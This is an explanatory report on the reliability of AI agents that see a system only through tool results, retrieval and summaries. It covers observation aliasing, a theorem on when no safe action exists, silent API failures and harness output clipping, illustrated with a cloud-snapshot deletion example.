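# Reliability of AI agents that know a system only through tool results and retrieval

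## How an agent learns about the system it acts on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling functions, known as tools, that search a database, read a file, issue a refund or delete a disk. Companies use agents for customer service, software engineering and running cloud infrastructure. In all of these jobs, the agent changes a system that it cannot inspect directly. The model reads the text that a tool returns about the system and chooses the next step based on that text.

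The text an agent receives always contains less information than the system does. Most of what is missing doesn't affect the task, but occasionally a missing fact determines whether an action is safe, and often nothing indicates that it is missing. An agent can therefore fail by misusing the information it has or by acting sensibly on incomplete information. A more capable model helps with the first problem but much less with the second, and it doesn't help at all when no available tool returns the missing fact.

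### The agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the cycle that nearly all agents follow. The model receives a request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. It replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the response to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and replies again, and the cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call.

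In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. The test output is all it knows about the fault until the second turn, when it reads the source file and the test file. On the third turn it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth it reports the fix in one sentence. The setup can be very simple. The agents in *You don't need long context* (2026) issue one shell command at a time, and each command and its result are added to the conversation.

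A model's context window is the text it can read when it chooses its next step. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier calls and their outputs all share this limited space. The model keeps no other record of the task between replies.

The program around the model is the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the model's action and collects the result, and one decides when to stop. The first of these matters most for what the agent can find out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, write the history of a task $u$ as a list of actions $a$ and observations $o$:

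$$H_t = (u, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)).$$

In a working agent, the model's next action depends on $C(H_t)$ rather than on all of $H_t$, where $C$ is the harness's procedure for building the context. That procedure may shorten an output, leave out an old exchange or replace it with a summary, so the model may never see some of the information the harness received.

### State, observation and belief

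The state is everything true of the system at a moment, meaning every record, permission and running job. An observation is whatever reaches the agent about the state, such as a tool response or a retrieved passage. The agent's belief is what it takes the state to be, as shown by its words and actions. Belief in this sense describes only the agent's behavior. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Evidence to Action* that a log of an agent's work shows what information was available and what the agent did, but does not establish what the model internally relied on.

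Aliasing occurs when two different states produce the same observation. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a lookup tool that returns the first matching reservation. The tool returns one reservation whether the customer has one or two, although details in the record may still reveal the difference. Aliasing is often harmless. It rules out a safe choice only when no single action is valid in every state that fits the observation, as *Global Coherence* (2026) proves.

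Some tool calls only read information. Others, which Lin and colleagues call consequential actions, change the system or have effects outside it. The distinction matters because, as Wang and colleagues explain, deleting a mistaken read from the history leaves everything as it was, but no edit to the history can undo a change to a record. A mistaken read can still do harm indirectly if the agent acts on it. Anthropic's software can run several reads at once, but it runs state-changing tools one at a time so that they do not conflict.

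A consequential action can also turn out well by luck. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent refunds the right charge in the right amount without checking that the charge was a duplicate. The action is valid because the state permits the refund, but nothing the agent has observed supports it.

### What a tool returns

A tool response has a status and some content. For a shell command, these are the return code and the printed output. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and the *Tools* section of its specification (2026) defines a field named `isError` for the status and separate fields for the content. If a model enters a departure date in the past, for instance, the tool returns `isError: true` and a message explaining the problem, and the model can correct the date and try again. A malformed request or a call to an unknown tool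 instead produces a protocol error, which the harness may pass on to the model but does not have to.

The status describes the call and doesn't guarantee that the content is complete, current or about the right thing. The standard's `resultType` field is easy to misread in this way because its value in ordinary responses is `complete`. This value means that the server needs no further input before it can answer, and the failed booking above has it too. Matching a schema doesn't guarantee that the content is right either. A schema declares the content's format, and a list with half its entries missing can still match it.

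Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, trace how content gets from an underlying resource, such as a database, to an agent. The service's interface exposes part of the resource to other programs. A wrapper, which is code that turns the interface into a tool the agent can call, passes on part of what the interface returned, and the agent interprets what it receives. A silent failure is a response that reports success but is wrong, incomplete or about something other than what the agent requested. In an example from the paper, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records."

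Retrieval is the usual way to bring documents into this loop. The retrieval software splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words each, and a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. If the limit is ten, the agent doesn't receive the eleventh-closest passage, even if it contains an exception the agent needs to know about.

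Compaction replaces a long interaction history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. Memory is a store of notes that carries over between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first.

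### An example: deleting unused snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a storage volume (a virtual disk) at one moment. Snapshots cost money and pile up, so "delete the unused ones" is a natural job for an agent. Suppose a company keeps 2,400 of them with AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. One holds a billing database. The company deleted the original volume in March, so this snapshot is the only copy, and an outside auditor uses its own account to restore it once a year.

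| Point on the path | What remains about the billing snapshot |
|---|---|
| System | Only copy of the billing database; source volume deleted in March; shared with the auditor, who restores it yearly; tagged as a production backup |
| Service's interface | ID, source volume ID, date, size, status, description, the tag `purpose: production_backup` and some technical fields |
| Wrapper | ID, source volume ID, date, size |
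| Harness | The same four fields, in a list of 500 snapshots out of 2,400 |
| Summary | One of "140 unused snapshots" |

The agent loses the most information at the first step, through what the interface leaves out. AWS's *Snapshot* lists 23 fields that the interface can return for a snapshot, and none of them records what depends on it, who else has access or when anyone last restored it. No field records whether the snapshot is unused, so the agent has to infer that. The obvious check is whether the source volume still exists. Deleting a volume leaves its snapshots intact, as AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* explains, so a missing volume is equally consistent with a leftover snapshot and the last surviving copy of the data. A snapshot made by copying another one also has an arbitrary volume ID, which AWS tells users not to rely on for any purpose. A search for that volume may find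 nothing while the original disk is in daily use.

An agent can get some of the missing information by requesting it. AWS's *DescribeSnapshots*, the reference page for the call that lists snapshots, includes a filter for snapshots that a given account can restore. An agent could use this filter to find the auditor's access if it had the auditor's account number and a reason to check. According to the same page, if a request names a snapshot that the caller has no permission to see, the service leaves it out of the results without returning an error, which makes this omission easier to miss.

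Suppose the wrapper's developer kept only four fields to save space, dropping the backup tag, and requested one page of 1,000 results. The interface supplies a token for fetching the next page, which also indicates that more records exist, but a wrapper that selects only certain fields can discard it. Glama's *aws_paginate*, a directory entry for one such tool, describes a workaround for this problem. By contrast, according to AWS's *describe-snapshots*, the company's own command-line program fetches every page unless the user turns that off. Two agents with the same model and permissions could therefore start from very different lists.

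The harness also limits the length of tool output. At roughly 50 tokens a record (a token is a word or a fragment of one), a page of 1,000 snapshots takes up 50,000 tokens. Claude Code's default limit for the output of an external tool is 25,000 tokens, according to Anthropic, and a sample configuration file from OpenAI for its Codex agent limits the stored output of each tool call to 12,000. A harness that cut the text at 25,000 tokens would keep 500 records. Claude Code instead saves oversized output to disk and puts a reference to the file in the conversation, so the agent can still get the full list if it reads the whole file.

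The agent now checks the 500 snapshots against the company's current volumes and finds 140 without a match. It then works on something else until the context window fills, and compaction reduces the check to one line: "Reviewed all snapshots; 140 unused, ready to delete." In this summary, "all" means 500 of 2,400 snapshots, and "unused" means "no matching volume." Both words read like findings, and the raw list the agent could have used to correct them is no longer in the context.

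AWS blocks the deletion of a snapshot that holds the root disk of a registered machine image (a template for starting new servers) and of any snapshot managed by its backup service. But it lets an owner delete a shared snapshot, and every other account then loses access. The billing snapshot is therefore lost unless the company has set up a recycle bin that retains it. AWS correctly reports that the deletion succeeded.

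The refusals can depend on facts that the agent's searches miss. A disabled machine image still prevents its snapshot from being deleted, but the standard listing omits disabled images. On AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, users reported refusals that named an image they could no longer find, and an AWS reply suggested that the image might be disabled. An agent that searched for images that use the snapshot would also get an empty list, with no error to indicate that the search was too narrow.

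Even a correct deletion may be unfinished when the response arrives. AWS accepts a request to delete a snapshot that is still being created, but deletes it only once the snapshot is complete, which can take a long time. AWS's tool server for agents, described in its *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, has a separate tool for checking on long-running tasks, because the first response to a call may contain only a task number and a note that work is under way.

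The pairs below recur well beyond storage. In each one, two different situations can leave the agent with the same text.

| Two situations | Text that fits both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found, or the search failed | An empty list, which some wrappers also return after a timeout | An error status that the wrapper passes on |
| All records, or the first page | 1,000 snapshots and no further remark | The next-page token or a total count |
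| True now, or true earlier | "No volume matches this snapshot," from a check made an hour ago | The time of the check, or a fresh one |
| This resource, or a similar one | "Status: completed," read from a snapshot with the same description | The ID attached to the status |
| Request accepted, or change completed | A successful response to a deletion request | A later read of the snapshot itself |
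| Said by the user, or found in a document | "Backups from before March can go," in a summary | A label giving the source of the sentence |

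## When a missing distinction rules out a safe choice

A wrapper that drops the tags from a list of snapshots does no harm if the agent only sorts the snapshots by size, but it may do great harm if the agent deletes snapshots. In November 2026 Xin Heng worked out the exact condition under which missing information leaves an agent with no choice that is sure to be safe, given as a theorem in *Global Coherence*.

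### The theorem and its proof

Let $X$ be the set of states the system might be in. An action is valid in a state $x$ if that state and the rules in force permit it, and $C(x)$ is the set of actions valid in $x$. The agent sees only an observation $\Omega(x)$, which for a language model is everything in its context. A deterministic policy $\pi$ is a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action.

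Heng's Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem concerns policies that choose a valid action in every state, so that $\pi(\Omega(x)) \in C(x)$ for all $x$. Such a policy exists if and only if

$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every observation } y.$$

In words, all the states that could lie behind an observation must share at least one valid action.

To prove this, suppose an always-valid policy exists, and take any observation $y$. The policy chooses the same action, $\pi(y)$, in every state that produces $y$, so that action must be valid in all of them and therefore belongs to the intersection for $y$. Conversely, suppose every intersection contains an action. A policy that picks one such action for each observation is always valid, because that action is valid in every state that produces the observation.

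The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses, so the same limit applies to a small model, a large model and a human expert reading the same screen. It also applies to a group of agents that only talk to each other. Each message depends only on the agents' observations and earlier messages, so their combined observations determine the whole discussion. If two states give the group the same initial observations, they lead to the same discussion and the same decision.

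Suppose a company must erase a departing customer's snapshots by midnight unless a court has ordered it to preserve them. The agent's tools return the customer's name but not whether a court order exists. The agent must delete the snapshots if there is no order and keep them if there is one, so no model or prompt can guarantee the right choice. If the company then allows the agent to pass doubtful cases to its lawyers, the agent has an action that is valid whether or not there is an order, even though it still can't see court orders.

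The theorem therefore applies only once someone has specified which actions count as valid. In the snapshot cleanup described earlier, keeping a doubtful snapshot is valid if the company considers needless storage a small waste, but invalid if it insists on removing every unused snapshot. Caution can also prevent progress, since an agent that refers every case to a lawyer never breaks a rule but never erases anything. *Global Coherence* proves the same result for actions whose loss is within a fixed margin of the best possible, so accepting a "good enough" action doesn't avoid the problem.

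### Earlier work on aliasing

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to perceive and act by trial and error*, called it "perceptual aliasing" when an agent's internal representation confuses different states of the world. They showed that perceptual aliasing destabilizes reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, credits Chrisman's 1992 work on perceptual aliasing and several later lines of research with studying how compressing an agent's history loses information the agent needs to act well.

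The general framework is the partially observable decision process. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that an action's effects can depend on any part of the state, but the agent can choose an action based only on what it observes now and what it remembers. In one of its examples, a robot can check for mail. Checking changes nothing, and the result shows whether there is mail only if the robot is in the mailroom. Anywhere else, the robot still gets a result, but it is unrelated to the mail. Similarly, an agent that searches the wrong account for a snapshot's users gets a result that doesn't show whether the snapshot is in use.

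### Guesses, hints and further queries

An agent can still guess when no action is certain to be valid. Suppose $k$ states produce the same observation, each has a valid action, and no action is valid in more than one of them. A policy that picks at random must use the same probabilities in all $k$ states, because it can't tell them apart. Its chances of success in the $k$ states therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one state the chance is no more than $1/k$. Choosing one valid action for each state and picking evenly among them gives a chance of $1/k$ in every state, so with ten such states the best chance an agent can guarantee is 10%.

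Guessing works better when the valid actions overlap. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant receives the same input in three different states. The right response is to ask a question or help in the first state, ask or refuse in the second, and refuse or help in the third. No response is right in all three, but choosing among the three responses with equal probability succeeds two-thirds of the time in every state. No policy can guarantee a higher success rate, because each response is right in only two states. A policy's success rates in the three states therefore add up to at most 2, so the lowest is at most two-thirds.

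The example also shows why a designer shouldn't look for conflicts by comparing states in pairs. Every two of these states share a right response, but all three do not. Li and Shen prove that with $m$ available actions, every conflicting set of states contains a conflicting group of at most $m$ states, so the designer doesn't need to check larger groups. When the agent must be right every time, this is because each action is ruled out by at least one state in the set. Choosing one such state for each action gives a group of at most $m$ states with no valid action in common.

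A partial hint may help less than expected. If four approvals are possible and each calls for a different action, one yes-or-no fact raises the best guaranteed chance of acting correctly from one in four to one in two, and certainty takes two such facts. *Global Coherence* proves that for $k$ such approvals, $b$ yes-or-no facts allow a guarantee of at most $1/\lceil k/2^b \rceil$.

Further queries make a guarantee possible exactly when the agent can choose a sequence of them whose answers divide the look-alike states into groups, where all the states in a group share a valid action. The answers don't have to identify the exact state. In the erasure case, one lookup in a register of court orders is enough, and the agent doesn't need to learn which court issued an order. Repeatedly looking up the snapshot's size would not separate the states. This assumes queries have no side effects. If each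 query uses up part of a limited budget, the agent may run out before it has separated the states.

### Hiding the deciding event from a model

*Global Coherence* also tests the argument on a language model. Heng built 40 tasks, each based on a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared parameter. The model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the version in force. The last event was one of three operations, each leaving a different version in force. Each task had two forms. One showed the last event, and the other redacted it, so the model received the same redacted text whichever operation had taken place. A random guess among the three versions would be right one time in three.

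| What the model could use | Tasks solved, event visible | Tasks solved, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 at each level | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| Separate planner and verifier roles | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 (one failed call) |
| A query tool that couldn't reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A query tool that could read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
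| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

When the event was hidden, no arrangement scored significantly above chance unless it supplied the missing fact. The theorem already guaranteed that, without that fact, no method could beat chance on average across the three equally likely cases. The column with the event visible is more informative about the model, because it rules out lack of skill as the explanation for the chance-level scores.

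The tasks required an answer, so they don't test whether the model would have declined to act. They also can't show how often real tool results leave out a fact needed to choose the right action. The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden, which suggests it recognized the gap, but a redacted log entry is probably easier to notice than 1,900 snapshots missing from a list.

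A companion study by Heng repeated the test with 80 new tasks on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when the text stated the current version. Without that statement, Opus solved 13 to 21, depending on the arrangement, and Haiku solved 0 to 6. Random guessing would solve about 27. Haiku scored so low because in 76 of the 80 tasks it named the version in force before the hidden event. Asking again or taking a vote can't correct an error that a model makes nearly every time.

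Outside a constructed test, it is harder to tell whether an agent lacked information or misused what it had. Li and Shen separate the two by calculating how well the best possible rule could perform with the same input. Any excess loss under that rule comes from missing information, and any further loss from the agent's own rule or its training. They applied the method to a controller that decides whether a small language model, SmolLM2, should help, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller received the policy in force and two on/off features computed from the model's internal activity. Human raters scored the responses, and the researchers converted the scores to losses from 0 to 1.

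On 96 requests, the best rule using only the controller's input lost about 0.11 more on average than a rule with access to everything recorded about each request. In one pair, picked afterward as an illustration, a request about an accessible meeting and a request for fabricated documents gave the controller identical input. The best single choice was to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for a controller that could tell them apart. More training can't close that gap because the input is the same for both requests. An agent can also fail when it can see the fact it needs. In *Global Coherence*, teams overspent a shared budget even though they could see its running total.

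### When a small risk justifies a check

The theorem is about guarantees, but a company may care more about average cost. Suppose a snapshot appears unused, but there is a 1% chance that someone still needs it. Deleting it wrongly would cost $10,000, keeping it needlessly would cost $20, and a reliable check would cost $1.

| Policy | Cost if in use (1%) | Cost if not in use (99%) | Expected cost |
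|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Keep | 0 | 20 | 19.80 |
| Check, then do what the result calls for | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the company permits needless storage, keeping is valid in both states and the theorem rules nothing out. Deleting is still the worst of these policies, even though it is the right decision 99 times in 100. An evaluation that counted only right decisions would rank deleting far above keeping, which is right once in 100.

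Checking is the cheapest policy when the chance of use is between 0.01% and about 95%, so the 1% estimate can be badly wrong without changing the answer. Without a check, the estimate matters much more, because deleting is cheaper than keeping if the chance of use is below about 0.2%, and the agent can't determine from the snapshot's record whether it is.

The check also has to distinguish snapshots that are in use from those that are not. If it misses one in ten snapshots that are in use, the expected loss from checking and then acting rises from 1 to 11. If it misses about 19%, checking is no better than keeping every snapshot. The search for a source volume can't make this distinction, as the earlier example showed. With the odds above, an agent that relied on it would run the search, delete the snapshot anyway and face an expected loss of 101.

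The risk also grows with the number of snapshots. For the 140 in the earlier example, the expected costs total 14,000 for deleting them all, 2,772 for keeping them all and 140 for checking each one. If the risks are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the snapshots is in use.

Huang gives the general form of this calculation, which is standard in decision theory. When an agent can't tell a group of histories apart, it must choose one action for all of them. The added expected loss is the expected loss from the best such action, minus the expected loss if the agent could choose separately for each history. It is zero exactly when all the histories that can occur share a best action. For the snapshot, it is 19.80, which is also the most that a perfect check is worth.

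Requiring a guarantee and minimizing the average loss can lead to different choices. Li and Shen prove that a rare state can make a guarantee impossible while adding little to the average loss. Calculating the average also requires putting a price on the lost billing data, which is much harder than pricing storage.

### What a summary must keep

A harness can refuse an invalid action that the model proposes, but its checker also works from a limited record. *Global Coherence* gives the example of a team that may run 20 commands. If the record shows only whether any runs are left, the checker can't distinguish 10 runs left from 1. A request for five runs is valid with 10 left but not with 1, so a checker that never accepts an invalid request has to refuse it in both cases. While any runs remain, it can accept only requests for a single run. Recording the number of runs left would let the checker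 accept larger requests when they are valid.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the summary of state $x$. A checker that reads only the summary can safely accept the actions that are valid in every state with that summary. It can be exact, accepting every valid action and no others, if and only if

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; C(x) = C(x').$$

Checking an action requires a stricter condition than choosing one. An agent needs only one action that is valid in all the look-alike states, such as asking for a single run. The checker has to judge any action the agent proposes, so the look-alike states must have exactly the same valid actions. The smallest exact summary has one label for each distinct set of valid actions. The 20-run budget requires 21 labels, which fit in five bits.

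A summary can also have enough detail to judge the next action but not the one after it. If agents always request one run at a time, a record of "some left" is enough to judge the next request, but once the checker approves that request, the record no longer shows whether any runs remain. A harness that updates its summary without rereading the system must therefore distinguish any two states in which the same sequence of later actions could require different decisions.

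Research on state abstraction, which shrinks a decision problem by merging states, has a related result. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves, ranging from the immediate effects and rewards of every action to only which action is best. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that planning with an abstraction that preserves only the best action can produce a bad plan for the original problem, and that also preserving that action's value prevents this. Two states can share a best action but differ greatly in value, and a planner that merges them misjudges the steps that lead to them. The compacted note "140 unused, ready to delete" has the same weakness, because it preserves only a recommendation.

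What an abstraction preserves also depends on its purpose. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something an agent needs to know to choose safely. Exact abstraction is of little use where no two situations are quite alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate versions. These can work well for average performance, but they may treat two snapshots as the same when they are nearly identical except that deleting one of them is forbidden.

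### Finding the fields that matter

A designer with limited context wants the smallest set of fields that keeps a checker exact. *Global Coherence* proves that finding this set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Any two states with different valid actions must differ in at least one chosen field, and choosing the fewest fields that meet this requirement amounts to Set Cover, a standard hard problem.

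Finding a sufficient set is easier if it doesn't have to be the smallest. Heng's method, certified refinement, has four steps:

1. Start with the fields already in use, or with none.
2. Search the modeled states for two that agree on every chosen field but have different valid actions.
3. If such a pair exists, add the cheapest field that separates it and search again.
4. When no such pair remains, try removing each field, starting with the most expensive, and leave it out if the set is still sufficient.

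If no available field separates a pair, the method reports "unresolved." Heng tested it without a language model, in a simulation of 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times. The method typically kept three or four of about 12 fields, and its overall cost was 28% of that of exposing them all. The resulting checker accepted no invalid actions and blocked no action that a checker with all the fields would have allowed.

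The original fields worked badly once the rules changed. A checker using the old fields and the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid actions. With the old fields and the new rules, it blocked 2,618 of the 11,161 valid actions. A new rule can therefore make a context insufficient even if no value in it changes. In 50 projects, the last rule was a purchasing freeze that no field reported, and the method returned "unresolved" every time.

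These guarantees hold only for the states and rules that the designer has modeled. For example, two AWS snapshots can match on every field but differ in whether an outside auditor needs them. If the designer has modeled that possibility, refinement finds the pair and reports "unresolved," unless the designer adds another source of information, such as AWS's filter by account. If the designer hasn't considered the auditor, the model contains no such pair, and the method certifies a set of fields that can't show whether an auditor needs a snapshot.

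## Tool responses that report success but are wrong or incomplete

Choosing the right fields helps an agent only if its tool calls return them. Information can be lost in the underlying resource, the service's interface, the wrapper or the harness. If the call still reports success, this is a silent failure, and the agent has no obvious reason to doubt the result.

### Seven places where a result can go wrong

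In September 2026, Singh and colleagues published an audit of ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to scientific databases and software. They grouped silent failures by where each one begins.

| Where the failure begins | Example |
|---|---|
| The resource itself | ChIP-Atlas, a database about gene regulation, files the protein phospho-SMAD3 under SMAD3, so the record no longer shows that the protein was phosphorylated |
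| The interface lacks a function | The ChIP-Atlas website offers an analysis of differences between samples that other programs can't request |
| The interface returns only part of the information | The website of AMPSphere, a peptide database, shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes or damage red blood cells, but the interface omits both figures |
| The wrapper lacks a function | AMPSphere's interface supplies totals for the whole database, but no ToolUniverse tool requests them |
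| The wrapper passes on only part of the information | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, drops each genome's quality scores |
| The agent can't use the result | A text-only model receives an image (developers report this problem, but the audit confirmed no case of it) |
| The agent misreads the result | An agent took a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a raw count, although the score is a logarithmic measure of statistical significance |

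Wrappers can lose fields by discarding them or by never requesting them. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants, receives a full record but copies only part of it, leaving out the field that shows which submitted reports count toward a variant's overall classification. The wrapper for CIViC, a database of cancer variants, never requests some of the information the interface could supply. In both cases, the agent gets a record with no sign that anything is missing.

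A tool can also return an empty value for information that exists elsewhere in the same system. BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, shows the organism for the model iRC1080 in its website's search results, but its API returns `null` for that field. An agent that sees only the API response could reasonably conclude that nobody recorded the organism.

To find these failures, Singh and colleagues had a language model compare each database's documentation, website, release notes and bug reports and list likely problems. An agent then ran queries designed to trigger each one. If the first query triggered the problem, the agent ran four more, with different inputs where possible. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They attributed 52 to the interface and 25 to the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

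Every test began with a suspected failure, so 91 out of 198 is the share of suspicions that proved correct, not the rate at which ordinary tool calls fail. The choice of databases may have raised the share further. Singh and colleagues report choosing the 15 from a sample of 63 because the documentation pointed to failures they could test, although elsewhere they describe the choice as random. The method also favors failures that show up as mismatches between documents, so it probably undercounts results that an agent misreads.

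The total also includes limitations that are not false reports of success. If an interface lacks a function, the agent may have nothing to call, whereas a wrapper that drops a quality score gives the agent a record that looks complete but isn't. The split between interface and wrapper is approximate, since the audit attributes one limit on search results to both.

### How a partial list becomes a claim of completeness

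The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), a public archive of more than 61,000 structures, limits a search through ToolUniverse to 1,000 results. If a researcher asks for every entry on a common type of structure and 4,000 match, the interface returns 1,000 and reports success. The ToolUniverse wrapper passes them on, and the agent writes, "These are the EMDB entries for this structure."

When a limit cuts short the list of results a tool returns, every entry is still correct, and the error appears only when the agent describes the list as complete. The limit does little harm in the interface but leads to a false scientific claim in the agent's answer. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification and give EMDB as an example.

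The 3,000 missing entries don't matter if the agent reports only that a particular entry exists, but they can make the answer false if it reports a total or an average, or says that no entry meets some condition. An agent that deletes things often depends on that last kind of claim, because it has to establish that nothing uses a resource before deleting it.

The first 1,000 results of a search on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, aren't a random sample. The website sorts results by relevance, but Singh and colleagues found that the default order in the programming interface (API) was different or unclear. An agent that reads only the first page could therefore see different trials from a person who ran the same search on the website.

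### Requests that a service only partly follows

A service can also return a complete answer to the wrong question. When a request contains a filter the service doesn't recognize, a strict service returns an error, while a lenient one ignores the filter and answers the rest. Lenient handling lets old programs keep working when an interface changes, but it hides spelling mistakes.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four versions of one search to a commercial service for finding people by job. The service uses `vp` for vice presidents and a comma in company-size ranges.

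| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | No filter | 160,884 |

All four responses had status 200, the web's standard code for success. The service accepted `vice_president` but found nobody with that value, so the answer reads as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. It discarded the range written with a hyphen, since the last row, which has no range, shows the same count. An agent that sent only the third request would have no other count to compare. An empty list might make the agent suspicious, but 160,884 people looks like an ordinary result.

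Li and colleagues then tried 219 altered values and names on services from 27 vendors, and excluded the alterations that the services still interpreted correctly. All 111 bad requests produced an error when the published schema stated the rule in a form a program could check, such as a list of allowed values. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of documentation, 44 of 61 bad requests failed without an error.

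This result is better evidence about automatic checking than about the vendors. The researchers sent every request through a gateway, and the gateway rejected 110 of the 111 before they reached a vendor. An agent that calls the same services directly might not get those errors. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company that runs the gateway.

Rules that only a human reader can apply are common. Of 2,501 public interface descriptions that Li and colleagues examined, 40.1% included at least one constraint in prose but not in the schema. Such prose may also be too vague for a model to follow. One service's department filter accepts at least 18 names, but its description gave only one example, "executive." The filter accepts `hr` but returns nothing for `human_resources` or `engineering`. Twelve models handling ordinary requests for people in a department did not choose an accepted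 name in any of 88 attempts.

Incomplete documentation can also lead an agent to make a less specific request than the task calls for. A car-listing service documented its condition filter as "used or new", but the filter also accepted `cpo` (certified pre-owned). Asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings. The service answered that request correctly, so comparing the response only with the request would not reveal the error.

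### A survey of 15 research services

The commercial services in *SilentProbe* had to be cheap and available through one gateway, so they are weak evidence about interfaces (application programming interfaces, or APIs) in general. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public services that researchers use to look up papers, genes, chemicals and software. In 11 of the 15, at least one plausible mistake produced a silent failure.

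For each service, the researchers ran a search without a filter, the same search with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. For example, in NCBI, the US center that hosts many biomedical databases, the organism filter goes inside the search text as `human[orgn]`, so a likely mistake is to send `organism=human` as a separate parameter. If the search with the misnamed filter returned the same count as the unfiltered search, the service had ignored the filter. The researchers also tested a valid filter with a mistyped value, such as a malformed date, and a request for more records per page than the service allows.

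| Mistake in the request | Services tested | Services that failed silently | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | 15 | 10 | ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds and their effects, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225 |
| Typo in a filter's value | 14 | 3 | Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical papers, returned counts 19 to 40 times too large |
| Too many records per page | 14 | 6 | GitHub's search returned fewer records than requested, with no error |

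The ChEMBL count was 691 times too large, the largest error in the survey. At the other end, iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The size of the error depends mainly on how much the ignored filter would have removed, so it doesn't measure how badly a service is built. The smaller error may be more dangerous, because a count that is 60% too high is harder to spot as wrong than a count in the millions.

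GitHub's search and iNaturalist failed silently on all three kinds of mistake. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected wrong filter names but shortened oversized pages without an error. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected all three kinds, which shows that a large public service can be strict. Semantic Scholar rejected wrong filter names, but its rate limit prevented testing the other two kinds of mistake.

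The survey shows what happens after an agent makes a mistake, but it doesn't establish how often agents make one. On nine of these services, agents with accurate documentation answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly. The risk is greatest when the documentation is out of date or the agent guesses a name. The response doesn't show that a filter was ignored, so detecting this takes another query. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which sends such queries automatically.

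### Output clipped by the harness

The harness may shorten a correct and complete response before it reaches the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in their own agent, which diagnoses faults in Linux systems from recordings of low-level activity. Their harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each tool result and deleted the rest. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. The model had room for the missing text, since the longest prompt filled less than 6% of its context window.

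The tools returned JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The fields always came in the same order, so clipping removed the same ones each time. When results were clipped, an early list of containers (isolated environments that run programs) reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but a later list did so in only 4.7%. The early list covered containers that started a new process during the recording. A faulty container that was already running could appear only in the later list.

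The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. The agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process, and between 0 and 24 out of 60 on faults in containers that were already running. This doesn't prove that clipping caused the difference, because faults in running containers may be harder to find.

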